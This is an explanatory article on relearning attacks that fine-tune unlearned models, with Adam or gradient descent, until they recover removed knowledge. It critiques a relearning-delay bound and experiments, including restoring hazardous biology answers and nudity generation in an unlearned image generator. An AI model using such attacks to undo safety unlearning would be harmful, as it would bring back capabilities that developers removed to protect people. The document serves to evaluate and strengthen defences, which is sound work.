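# Relearning Attacks on Unlearned Models: Why Resistance to Gradient Descent May Not Hold Against Adam

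## What is a relearning attack, and how do gradient descent and Adam differ?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Developers use it when a person asks a company to erase personal data, or when a model reproduces copyrighted text or has learned information that could help someone cause serious harm. The chosen data are called the forget set, and the data on which the model should still perform well are called the retain set. A relearning attack trains an unlearned model further to recover what the unlearning removed.

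Unlearning and relearning are both usually forms of training, which needs an optimizer, a rule that turns the gradient of a loss (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) into a change of the model's parameters. Gradient descent is the simplest such rule and the easiest to analyse mathematically. Most people who train large models use Adam, which dates from 2014, or a variant called AdamW. Researchers have designed and scored some unlearning methods by how slowly a model relearns the forget set under gradient descent, but the speed may be quite different under Adam.

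### Unlearning and its yardstick

The surest way to unlearn is to discard the model and train a new one without the forget set. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, call this exact unlearning, and the resulting retrained model serves as the ideal outcome. It is rarely affordable for a large model, and sometimes the original data are no longer available. Approximate unlearning instead starts from the trained weights and adjusts them for a limited number of steps, in the hope of ending up with something close to the retrained model. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the usual recipe for language models as the minimization of a sum:

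forget loss(θ) + weight × retain loss(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the model's parameters. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss is low when it does well on the retain set, and the weight sets the balance between the two losses. The crudest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, and the method that uses it is called gradient ascent.

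Successful unlearning can mean different things. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes removing the influence of particular data points, which privacy requires, from removing all the knowledge a model could derive from them, which is the aim in safety and copyright cases. A model retrained without the forget set is a natural standard for privacy, but a weaker one for hazardous knowledge, because a model can sometimes infer a fact from data outside the forget set.

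Even for privacy, the target accuracy on the forget set is above zero. When Tran and Woo removed a random 30% of an image classifier's training images, a model retrained without them still labelled 47.0% of them correctly, because it had trained on many other pictures of the same kinds of object. SalUn, one of the unlearning methods they compared, came close at 50.7%. But its accuracy on the retain set fell to 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model, so a method can score plausibly on the forget set while badly damaging the model elsewhere.

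A deeper problem is that accuracy measures a model's outputs, while the information is stored in its weights. A network could still compute the right answer in its middle layers and then scramble it in the last one. Its accuracy on the forget set would be very low, but a few training steps on the last layer would undo the scrambling. Something like this does seem to happen. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied the same relearning attack to checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from two unlearning methods with almost identical accuracy on the forget set, and found that consistently less of the forgotten information came back under one method than under the other. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of relearning raised a Llama model's accuracy on forgotten questions by 27 percentage points after one unlearning method, RMU, and by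 30 points after a variant of it. The same experiments also showed that a model may seem to resist relearning only because unlearning has severely damaged it.

### The attack and what the attacker controls

Fan and colleagues write the attack, too, as a minimization. The attacker starts from the unlearned weights θᵤ and looks for a change δ that makes a relearning loss small:

minimize over δ: relearning loss(θᵤ + δ)

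A relearning attack typically minimizes the ordinary training loss on a small set of examples. The attacker needs either the model's weights, which are available for any openly released model, or access to a paid fine-tuning service, where the provider decides which settings customers can change.

An attacker who holds the weights controls all of the training. The data can be a handful of forget-set examples. Fan and colleagues reversed the unlearning of a 7-billion-parameter model with a single pass over 20 to 60 of them. The attacker also picks the optimizer, the learning rate (the number that scales each step) and the number of steps, and can stop at whichever checkpoint works best. The defender supplies the starting weights, but the attacker can alter them before training, train only some of them, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on.

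In the best-known demonstration, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that the relearning data need not contain the forgotten information. One of their tests used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. They took a small language model that had learned these pairs, made it unlearn ten authors by gradient ascent, and then fine-tuned it on text that mentioned only one book by each author. They then asked the model for the other books. For one author, the original model had answered "Le Petit Sultan" and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 30 steps of relearning, the model again answered "Le Petit Sultan", though that title appeared nowhere in the relearning text.

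As a control, Hu and colleagues used the same relearning text to fine-tune a copy of the base model that had never seen the invented authors, and it produced none of the missing titles. The unlearned model recovered 40% of them after 30 steps, so the titles must still have been in its weights. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent, relearning on general public text raised the average quality of answers to questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale. In a toy experiment with lists of first names, Hu and colleagues found that training on one name of a pair also made the other more likely, as long as the pair had occurred often enough in the original data. They interpret this to mean that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the associations between words in place.

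The attack did not always work, and recovery got harder the longer the unlearning had run. More relearning could also lower the success rate. In the TOFU test, it fell from 40% after 30 relearning steps to 20% after 60. By step 48, the model was producing "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of the only title in its relearning text.

That unevenness has already affected one ranking of relearning texts, which depended partly on the number of training steps. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, ordered the texts by how close their topic was to the forgotten material and found that closer texts recovered more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noted that BLUR trained on each text for one full pass, so longer texts got more steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and counted the best result during training, most of the closer texts' advantage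 disappeared. Similarity of sentence form predicted recovery better than similarity of topic did.

### The update rules

The optimizer is another such setting. Write gₜ for the gradient at step t and η for the learning rate. Gradient descent is then a single line:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Strictly, gₜ comes from the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses the same formula with a gradient from a small random batch, which is noisier and far cheaper. SGD with momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, uₜ, and steps along that:

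uₜ = β uₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η uₜ

With β = 0.9, a steady gradient can build up to as much as ten times its single-step effect, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel out. All parameters still share one learning rate. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, Ranganath (2026) identifies this as a serious limitation for language models, because gradients in different parts of the model can differ greatly in size.

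Adam gives every parameter a step size of its own. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set it out, the algorithm keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (the first moment, m) and one of the squared gradient (the second moment, v):

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, so in the early steps they are too small. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each by the weight it has accumulated so far:

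m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The update divides the corrected first moment by the square root of the corrected second moment:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸ as defaults.

Suppose a model has two parameters, A and B, whose gradients at the first step are 10 and 0.1, and both optimizers use a learning rate of 0.001.

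| | Parameter A | Parameter B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 0.1 |
| **Gradient-descent step** | **0.01** | **0.0001** |
| First moment m | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second moment v | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Corrected first moment m̂ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Corrected second moment v̂ | 100 | 0.01 |
| **Adam step** | **0.001** | **0.001** |

Gradient descent moves A a hundred times as far as B, whereas Adam moves both by the same amount because it divides each gradient by its own size. Raising the learning rate does not make gradient descent behave like Adam, because the rate needed to move B by 0.001, which is 0.01, would also move A by 0.1.

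Without the bias correction, both Adam steps would be about three times as large. The constant ε has no visible effect at these gradient sizes, but it would halve the step of a parameter whose gradient was 10⁻⁸.

On later steps the Adam ratio is no longer exactly one. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, the first moment shrinks towards zero while the second does not, so the steps become small. Kingma and Ba describe the ratio as a signal-to-noise ratio and point out that the learning rate roughly caps the size of each step. They also note that multiplying every gradient by a constant does not change the steps, apart from the effect of ε, because the constant cancels. Under gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, by contrast, gradients a hundred times smaller produce steps a hundred times smaller.

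AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all parameters towards zero at each step to discourage extreme values. It multiplies the parameters by a number slightly below one, separately from the gradient-based update, so that the division by √v̂ₜ does not rescale the decay.

### The long narrow valley

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point, and the curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

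A loss with a large condition number looks like a long, narrow valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes very gently toward a distant lowest point. Someone who always walks straight downhill, with strides proportional to the slope, will mostly cross from one wall to the other. If the strides are too long, each one lands higher up the opposite wall than the last, but strides short enough to prevent this make very slow progress along the floor.

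For example, suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²). The curvatures are 100 and 1, so the condition number is 100. Gradient descent diverges along x if the learning rate exceeds 0.02. A rate of 0.01 brings x to zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. If the condition number were 10,000 and the learning rate again brought x to zero in one step, halving y would take about 6,900 steps.

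For neural networks, this picture is only a local approximation. The Hessian changes with the weights, and some of its eigenvalues may be zero or negative, in which case the ratio no longer has its simple meaning. The Hessian also depends on the data, so the same weights have different Hessians for the loss on the forget set and the loss on the retain set. An unlearning method can therefore try to leave the model at the far end of a narrow valley for the forget set alone. Tran and Woo's method is based on this idea.

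### Why an attacker gets Adam by default

People can end up using Adam without any theory of curvature, because its variant AdamW is the dominant optimizer for both pretraining and fine-tuning large language models, according to Ranganath. It is dominant even though its two running averages take up about 8 gigabytes of extra memory per billion parameters. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, looked up the pretraining optimizers of prominent language models. Every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, a newer optimizer that treats weight matrices as wholes. The models trained with Muon still used AdamW for some of their parameters.

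The main reason is that Adam works better on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tuned both optimizers carefully on a small language model, and SGD with momentum finished with a loss about 8% higher than Adam's. The cause is less clear. Researchers have attributed the gap to the uneven frequency of words, the mixture of different components in a transformer, and the noise in the gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that no single factor accounts for it, and that SGD can match or beat Adam when batches are small. Relearning attacks often use small batches (eight examples in Hu and colleagues' TOFU test), so Adam's advantage in pretraining may not fully carry over to an attack. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD also matched or beat AdamW in reinforcement learning,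 when language models trained on automatically checkable rewards.

Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to remove noise, have a similar history, but habit played a larger part in the choice of optimizer. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, observe that three well-known papers on diffusion for text and similar data all used AdamW, with settings copied from one paper to the next and never compared with alternatives. In their own comparison of seven optimizers, which did not include plain SGD, AdamW was a strong default, but others beat it on two of four tasks. Schaipp (2025), in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, tested SGD on simulated fluid flows and found that it did clearly worse than Adam. Tran and Woo write that the image generator Stable Diffusion cannot be trained with gradient descent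 alone, and they switched to Adam for that part of their work.

An attacker who copies a standard fine-tuning recipe will probably use AdamW, as Hu and colleagues did on all three of their benchmarks. But much of the theory of relearning resistance (how much training an attacker needs to recover the forgotten material) assumes gradient descent, including the bound that Tran and Woo derive for their measure, relearning convergence delay. This assumption could mislead developers if Adam speeds up some attacks more than others, because the method that resists gradient descent longest may not resist Adam longest. For example, suppose one unlearned model takes 500 steps to relearn under gradient descent and another takes 200, but under Adam they take 40 and 60. A developer who chose by the gradient descent results would release the model that is weaker against Adam. The question is therefore whether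 a ranking of unlearning methods obtained with one optimizer holds under another.

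## What does resistance measured under gradient descent establish?

Fast relearning under gradient descent is stronger evidence that unlearning failed than slow relearning is that it worked. If an unlearned model recovers its forget set much sooner than a retrained model learns it, the unlearning probably left traces of the data in the weights. If it recovers slowly, the resistance may hold only for that attack, with that learning rate and optimizer.

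In a paper in the Findings of the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Tran and Woo tried to give slow relearning a more rigorous basis. They defined a score for it, proved an upper bound on the score under gradient descent, and built an unlearning method around the proof. But the bound only limits the maximum time relearning can take, and a developer needs to know the minimum.

### Relearning convergence delay

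The idea comes from transfer learning. A model pretrained on relevant data learns a new task faster than a randomly initialized one, even if both start with similar accuracy, so training speed can reveal knowledge that accuracy doesn't measure. Earlier researchers had timed relearning in seconds. Tran and Woo wanted a measure based on the mathematics of convergence, which might also suggest how to slow relearning.

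Let E(t) be the model's error on the forget set after the attacker has trained for time t, and let E* be the error of a model fully trained on that set. The relearning convergence delay is the area between the two:

delay = ∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt

The error can be the training loss or the share of wrong answers. Nobody can train forever, so in practice the integral becomes a sum over K rounds of training:

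delay over K rounds = sum from t = 0 to K of [E(t) − E*]

Two unlearned models can have the same accuracy before an attack but delays that differ tenfold. Suppose both get half of the forget set wrong and can eventually reach zero error. If one loses half of its remaining error in each epoch (a full pass over the data), its delay is 1. If the other loses only 5% per epoch, its delay is 10.

The area also depends on where the curve starts. Suppose a third model gets everything wrong at first and then loses 10% of its remaining error per epoch. Its delay is also 10, although it relearns twice as fast as the second. A high score can therefore come from slow relearning, a high initial error, or both.

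A longer relearning delay may not always be better. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes an older index that divides the unlearned model's relearning time by the retrained model's. A ratio far below 1 suggests that information remains, while one far above 1 may mean that the unlearning changed the weights too much, which could itself reveal to an adversary what the developer removed. Tran and Woo's method aims to maximize the delay, but their experiments treat the retrained model as the ideal. Matching the retrained model's relearning time seems the better target for privacy, though a developer worried about hazardous knowledge might want a longer delay.

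### How curvature limits the delay

Tran and Woo's main result, Theorem 4, applies when the error is the loss and the attacker uses gradient descent. Lₜ is the loss on the forget set after t steps, L* is its minimum, and gₜ is its gradient. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian are λ₁ and λ_d, and κ = λ₁/λ_d is the condition number.

The proof begins by showing that the gradient cannot be tiny while the loss is still far above its minimum. If the loss curves upward by at least λ_d in every direction, then a second-order expansion around the current weights gives

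L* ≥ Lₜ + gₜ · (θ* − θₜ) + (λ_d/2) ‖θ* − θₜ‖²

where θ* are the weights at the minimum. The right-hand side is smallest when θ* − θₜ equals −gₜ/λ_d. Substituting that value and rearranging gives a lower bound on the gradient's size:

‖gₜ‖² ≥ 2λ_d (Lₜ − L*)

The next inequality concerns a single step of gradient descent. Since the loss curves upward by at most λ₁, a step with learning rate η leads to

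Lₜ₊₁ ≤ Lₜ − η(1 − ηλ₁/2) ‖gₜ‖²

The guaranteed decrease is greatest when η = 1/λ₁, the learning rate that Tran and Woo assume. It is then ‖gₜ‖²/(2λ₁). Replacing the squared gradient with its lower bound gives

Lₜ₊₁ − L* ≤ (1 − 1/κ)(Lₜ − L*)

Each step thus removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining loss gap. After t steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ≤ e^(−t/κ) times its initial value. This bound also assumes that the condition number never rises during training, so its initial value can be used for every step.

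The integral of e^(−t/κ) from zero to infinity is κ. The result is

0 ≤ delay ≤ κ (L₀ − L*)

Everything before the integration is textbook material. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the same geometric decay with the same step size, and *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves the gradient bound in a few lines by completing the square. Tran and Woo add the area under the curve and its use as a design target for unlearning.

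For a condition number of 100 and an initial loss gap of 2, the delay is at most 200. The loss gap is at most about 0.74 after 100 steps and 0.013 after 500.

Doubling either factor doubles the bound, but doubling the condition number lengthens the attack more than doubling the initial gap does. By the same formula, 461 steps are enough to bring the gap from 2 down to 0.02. Doubling the initial gap to 4 raises this to only 530 steps, because gradient descent removes a high loss quickly, while doubling the condition number to 200 raises it to 921. Raising the loss on the forget set therefore improves the delay score far more than it lengthens the attack.

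The finite sum could also miss much of the bound when the condition number κ is large. Tran and Woo show that cutting the integral off after K steps loses at most κ(L₀ − L*)e^(−K/κ), and describe this error as shrinking exponentially in K. But it shrinks more slowly when κ is larger, so the models that the theory rates as most resistant also need the longest test. With κ = 100 and a gap L₀ − L* of 2, stopping after 100 steps could miss up to 74 of the possible 200. With κ = 10,000, it could miss up to 99% of the bound.

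### An upper bound is not a guarantee

Tran and Woo describe their bound as the worst case of a relearning attack, the effort that ensures success. This is the worst case for the attacker, who will need no more effort than this under the theorem's assumptions. A developer would want a minimum effort below which no attack succeeds, but the only minimum in the theorem is zero.

In the valley from the previous section, with loss ½(100x² + y²) and condition number 100, the delay depends heavily on where unlearning leaves the model. If it leaves the model on the steep wall, at x = 0.2 and y = 0, the loss is 2. Gradient descent with the theorem's learning rate of 0.01 reaches the bottom in one step, and the delay is 2. If it leaves the model on the valley floor, at x = 0 and y = 2, the loss is also 2 but falls by only about 2% per step, and the delay is about 100. The bound is 200 in both cases.

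Making the valley narrower does not necessarily slow relearning. If the loss is ½(10,000x² + y²) and the model starts on the steep wall at x = 0.02, the bound rises to 20,000, but the model still reaches the bottom in one step at the theorem's learning rate. The delay is 2, compared with 100 in the wider valley, even though the wider valley's bound is a hundred times lower. An unlearning method could therefore raise the condition number a great deal without making relearning any slower. To slow relearning, it would also have to leave the model where the remaining error lies mostly along the flat directions.

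In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to an earlier defence against harmful fine-tuning that also relied on a large condition number. They call a large condition number "necessary but not sufficient" for slow convergence, because training can progress quickly even when the upper bound on the loss falls slowly. They bound the loss from both above and below, and in their analysis the size of the gradients near the released weights also matters.

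Gradient descent can be slow when the condition number κ is large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Transformers Need Adam* that, for some quadratic loss and some starting point, at least 1 − 2/(κ + 1) of the loss gap remains after each step, whatever the fixed learning rate. For κ = 100, that is about 98%. This shows only that a bad case exists. A guarantee for an unlearned model would also require showing that unlearning put the model at such a point, which Tran and Woo's theorem does not address.

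### Convexity and the falling condition number

The bound also depends on assumptions that neural networks tend to violate. Tran and Woo state the theorem for a convex loss, but the proof needs strong convexity, meaning the curvature stays above some positive minimum in every direction. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the condition number is infinite and the theorem places no limit on the delay.

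Researchers have found zero eigenvalues in trained networks, and also negative ones, which rule out even ordinary convexity. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed the exact Hessian of a small classifier of handwritten digits and found it "extremely singular", and more so with more hidden units. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found small negative eigenvalues even when training continued long after progress had stopped. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports the same pattern in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, after hundreds of epochs of training. It attributes the mass of eigenvalues near zero to the large number of parameters relative to the 50,000 training examples. A forget set is smaller than the full training set, so its loss probably has even more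 flat directions. For simplified networks without nonlinearities, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives the exact number of zero eigenvalues in the main part of the Hessian from the widths of the input and output layers and the rank of the weights.

There is a partial repair. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, note that strong convexity fails for most machine-learning models, and even for some linear regressions with two features. They recommend assuming the lower bound on the gradient directly, with some positive constant μ in place of λ_d:

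½ ‖gₜ‖² ≥ μ (Lₜ − L*)

This Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition allows non-convex losses with many equally good minima, and gradient descent still converges at the same rate. The rest of the proof then holds. However, Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can be hard to verify for a given function. The repaired theorem is also still an upper bound.

The repair also weakens the case for using the condition number as a design target. In a more general version of their result, Tran and Woo replace the eigenvalues at the unlearned weights with two constants, β and μ, that bound the curvature everywhere. The ratio β/μ depends only on the loss function and the forget set, not on the weights, so unlearning can increase only the loss gap. The local version does depend on the weights, but its proof assumes that the curvature at one point holds all the way to the minimum. This is exactly true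 for a quadratic loss, but the curvature is then the same everywhere, so unlearning could not change it either.

Tran and Woo assume that the condition number falls throughout training, citing 2024 work by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a related but different result, that the Hessians of different parts of a network, such as the attention and embedding layers of a transformer, tended to become more alike with training. They also found that the eigenvalues of the whole Hessian were spread roughly symmetrically around zero before training, so about half were negative, and that most of the negative ones disappeared as training went on. The condition number in the theorem is therefore undefined at initialization, where the assumption implies it should be highest. Tran and Woo do not report measured condition numbers for any of their models, so their experiments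 cannot show whether it fell in training or rose in unlearning.

### A method built on the two factors

The bound is a product of the condition number and the loss gap, and Tran and Woo designed their method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning, to raise both. Each step updates the weights as follows:

θₜ = α θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θ_random − η g_retain + cη g_forget

The g_retain term is ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, which keeps the model useful. The g_forget term is gradient ascent on the forget set, which raises the loss gap. The small factor c, set to 0.01 in the classification experiments, keeps the ascent from destabilizing training.

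The first two terms are meant to raise the condition number. At every step, the method shrinks the current weights slightly and adds a small amount of freshly drawn random weights, in proportions set by α. Tran and Woo reason that if training lowers the condition number, pushing the model back towards a random initialization should raise it. They used α = 0.9999 for two of their datasets and 0.99999 for the third. At 0.9999, the original weights would shrink to half their size in about 6,900 steps if the gradients did not rebuild them.

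The mixing, however, is mostly weight decay with a little noise, which is not quite what the argument requires. Each step draws new random numbers, so the draws largely cancel out. If the mixing ran alone with α = 0.9999, the spread of the weights would settle at about 0.7% of what is usual for an initialized network. This contradicts Tran and Woo's claim that enough steps would turn any weights into ordinary random ones. The mixing may well be a good way to weaken old information, but its success would not show that the condition number was the reason.

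Tran and Woo also derive an upper bound on the retain-set error, which grows with the strength of both the gradient ascent and the mixing. When they varied α for a vision transformer, too much noise ruined the model, while too little left the forget set largely intact. Between these extremes, more noise increased the delay and slightly reduced accuracy.

### The classification experiments

Tran and Woo tested the method in 24 settings. They used three labelled image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and two architectures, a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a vision transformer (ViT). In each setting, they removed 30% or 50% of the training data, either as randomly chosen images or as whole classes.

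They compared three versions of their own method with four others. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set and relies on the model's tendency to forget data it is no longer trained on. Random labelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from its original predictions, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for that set.

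The relearning attack trained each model on the whole forget set for 100 epochs, using SGD with a batch size of 128. Each model's score was the sum of its error rates after each epoch. A model that never recovered anything would score about 100 times its initial error rate, or about 50 if it began with half of the forget set wrong.

They also calculated each model's average gap from the retrained model, which is the mean absolute difference in their accuracy on the various datasets and in their scores on a membership inference attack. This attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. The table gives the average gaps in two settings with randomly chosen images and one set of delay scores, for which Tran and Woo do not name the dataset.

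| Method | Delay score | Delay relative to retraining | Average gap: ResNet50, TinyImageNet, 30% | Average gap: ViT, CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 44.91 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| SalUn | 42.01 | 0.94 | 0.115 | 0.145 |
| Their method, noise only | 31.05 | 0.69 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Their method, ascent and noise | 31.05 | 0.69 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Random labels | 30.82 | 0.69 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
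| Their method, ascent only | 10.95 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| SCRUB | 8.37 | 0.19 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.32 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.129 |

The low scores are the most informative. The fine-tuned model's score of 4.32 means that its error averaged only about 4% over the 100 epochs, compared with about 45% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning and SCRUB evidently left much of the forget set easy to relearn, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any theorem.

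The high scores are harder to interpret. SalUn comes closest to retraining, but its accuracy on the retain set is low, so its delay could be due as much to general damage as to forgetting. The versions of Tran and Woo's method that include noise are much less open to this doubt because they combine a high delay with a small average gap. This is their main empirical result, but it does not confirm the theory behind the method. Random labelling does not use curvature, yet its delay is almost the same. Adding gradient ascent to the noise also makes no difference to the score, although the two are supposed to raise separate factors of a product.

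Much of the ranking may reflect how much each model got wrong before relearning began. For the ViT on CIFAR-100 with half the data removed, the initial error on the forget set was 8% after fine-tuning, 14% after SCRUB, 18% after gradient ascent alone, 45% after random labelling and 48% after either version with noise. It was 50% for the retrained model and 55% after SalUn. The delay scores in the table follow the same order, except that SalUn and the retrained model swap places. Dividing each delay by the initial error, or comparing only models with the same initial error, would better measure the speed of relearning.

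### When the attack is too weak to tell

The experiments on forgetting whole classes come close to such a comparison, because nearly all the methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to about zero. (The column headings in Tran and Woo's tables seem to be in the wrong order, since as printed a retrained model would fail on every retained test image.) With the initial errors almost equal, differences in delay should mostly reflect how fast the models relearn. The average gaps are also small and less informative than before. For ResNet50 on TinyImageNet with 30% of the classes removed, fine-tuning and the noise-only version both had a gap of 0.012.

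Tran and Woo ran the attack with learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁴, the class-wise scores differed clearly between methods. Random labelling tended to have a high delay but a larger average gap, fine-tuning and SCRUB tended to have a low delay and a smaller gap, and Tran and Woo's method did reasonably well on both. The scores moved closer together as the learning rate fell, and at 10⁻⁶ they were nearly indistinguishable, probably because no model recovered much within 100 epochs and every model's error stayed near its maximum.

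A developer who ran only the weakest attack would have found that every method resisted relearning almost perfectly. That result would have been correct for that attack, but it would not have helped the developer choose between the methods. Tran and Woo conclude that the learning rate should be large enough to separate the methods but not so large that training fails to converge.

With randomly chosen images, the ranking stayed much the same at all three learning rates, which Tran and Woo interpret as evidence that the measure is consistent. But the ranking could also have stayed the same because the attack barely changed the models. In that case, each score is roughly the initial error multiplied by the number of epochs, so the ranking would be stable even if the scores didn't measure relearning at all.

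Even the largest of the three learning rates was cautious, at a hundredth of the 0.01 that Tran and Woo had originally used to train ResNet50 with SGD. They chose fixed rates because matching the rate to the curvature, as the theorem does with 1/λ₁, requires the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at every step, which takes a lot of computation. The experiments also use small batches instead of the full gradient, and they measure the share of wrong answers instead of the loss. The scores are still empirical measurements, but because of these differences the bound does not strictly apply to them.

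The choice of relearning data also limits the result. Training on the forget set teaches the correct labels to any model, including one that has never seen them, so some recovery is inevitable and is informative only when compared with that of a retrained model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forget set still rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. Since the fine-tuning data included none of the forgotten examples, the information must have come largely from the weights. A delay score computed only from training on the forget set would not measure recovery through retain-set training.

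The definition of relearning convergence delay does not specify a training algorithm, so anyone can compute the score for a different optimizer. The theorem applies only to gradient descent, because its proof relies on the gradient-descent update at every step. When Tran and Woo switched to Adam for an image generator, their method's advantage disappeared.

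## What happened when unlearned image generators were attacked with Adam?

Tran and Woo used Adam to attack eight unlearned versions of an image generator, and all eight relearned at nearly the same rate. The versions that included parts of their method relearned slightly faster than those without. In their SGD tests on image classifiers, by contrast, delay scores had differed by a factor of ten. They conclude that their method is less effective against attackers who use Adam. That may be true, but too much else changed between the two sets of tests to tell whether Adam was the cause.

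### Removing nudity and bringing it back

The aim of unlearning was to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model that turns text prompts into images, from producing nude images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image, guided by the prompt.

Tran and Woo started from two existing removal methods. ESD trains the network so that its prediction for an unwanted prompt matches the original model's prediction for an empty prompt. For SalUn, which also appeared in the classification tests, they generated 800 images with nudity and 800 without to find the weights that matter most for the concept. They then trained those weights much as in ESD.

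They tested each method alone, with gradient ascent, with noise, and with both. Suppose the original model predicts p for an unwanted prompt and p₀ for an empty one. Plain ESD trains the network to predict p₀ for the unwanted prompt, whereas the gradient-ascent version trains it to predict 2p₀ − p. This target is as far from p₀ as p is, but on the opposite side, so training pushes the model past neutral and away from the concept. The noise versions mixed a small amount of random weights into the model at every step, as in the classification tests.

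The attack then trained each unlearned version to copy the original model. If pᵤ is the attacked model's prediction for a noisy image and a prompt, and p is the original model's prediction for the same inputs, the attack minimizes the average of

‖pᵤ − p‖²

The delay score adds up this error throughout relearning. Tran and Woo used Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, reasoning that gradient descent alone cannot train Stable Diffusion.

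The experiment is more useful as a measure of how much training it takes to get from each unlearned model back to the original than as a realistic attack, because anyone who has the original model can simply use it. A real attacker would more likely train on a collection of images, and different unlearning methods might do better against that.

### Eight nearly equal scores

Tran and Woo also scored each version before the attack. For the nudity score, they generated 1,000 images from ten prompts in I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and calculated the share that an automatic detector classified as nude. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), they generated another 1,000 images of ten unrelated kinds of object and compared their statistics with those of real photographs. A lower FID means the generated images are more like the real ones.

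| Version | Delay score under Adam | Change from base method | Nudity score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 538.0 | – | 0.413 | 0.880 |
| ESD + ascent | 526.7 | −2.1% | 0.415 | 0.515 |
| ESD + noise | 524.1 | −2.6% | 0.224 | 0.510 |
| ESD + both | 517.2 | −3.9% | 0.330 | 0.428 |
| SalUn | 530.4 | – | 0.500 | 1.938 |
| SalUn + ascent | 523.8 | −1.2% | 0.337 | 0.627 |
| SalUn + noise | 525.4 | −0.9% | 0.272 | 0.742 |
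| SalUn + both | 506.5 | −4.5% | 0.250 | 0.350 |

Before the attack, the additions mostly helped. Noise nearly halved the nudity scores of both methods, and every addition improved the FID. But all six modified versions relearned faster than the method they were based on, and for each method, the version with both additions relearned fastest. The highest and lowest delay scores differ by only about 6%.

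After relearning, all the versions produced images much like the original model's. The images were also so similar across versions that Tran and Woo show them as a single row. Tran and Woo do not report nudity scores for the relearned models, so it is unclear whether a 6% difference in delay would matter to an attacker.

The delay scores follow FID more closely than they follow the nudity score. For both ESD and SalUn, versions with a lower FID always had a shorter delay. One possible explanation is that the versions with additions damaged the rest of the model less, which left it closer to the original and with less to relearn. The longer delays of plain ESD and SalUn would then partly reflect general damage to the model. SalUn's long delay on the classifiers may have had the same cause.

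### "Comparable" or more vulnerable?

In the main text, Tran and Woo interpret these scores as evidence that their additions, especially noise, make the model more susceptible to relearning, and suggest that Adam's dynamics are responsible. In the appendix, they call the same scores "comparable" and conclude that their versions and the existing methods are similarly vulnerable.

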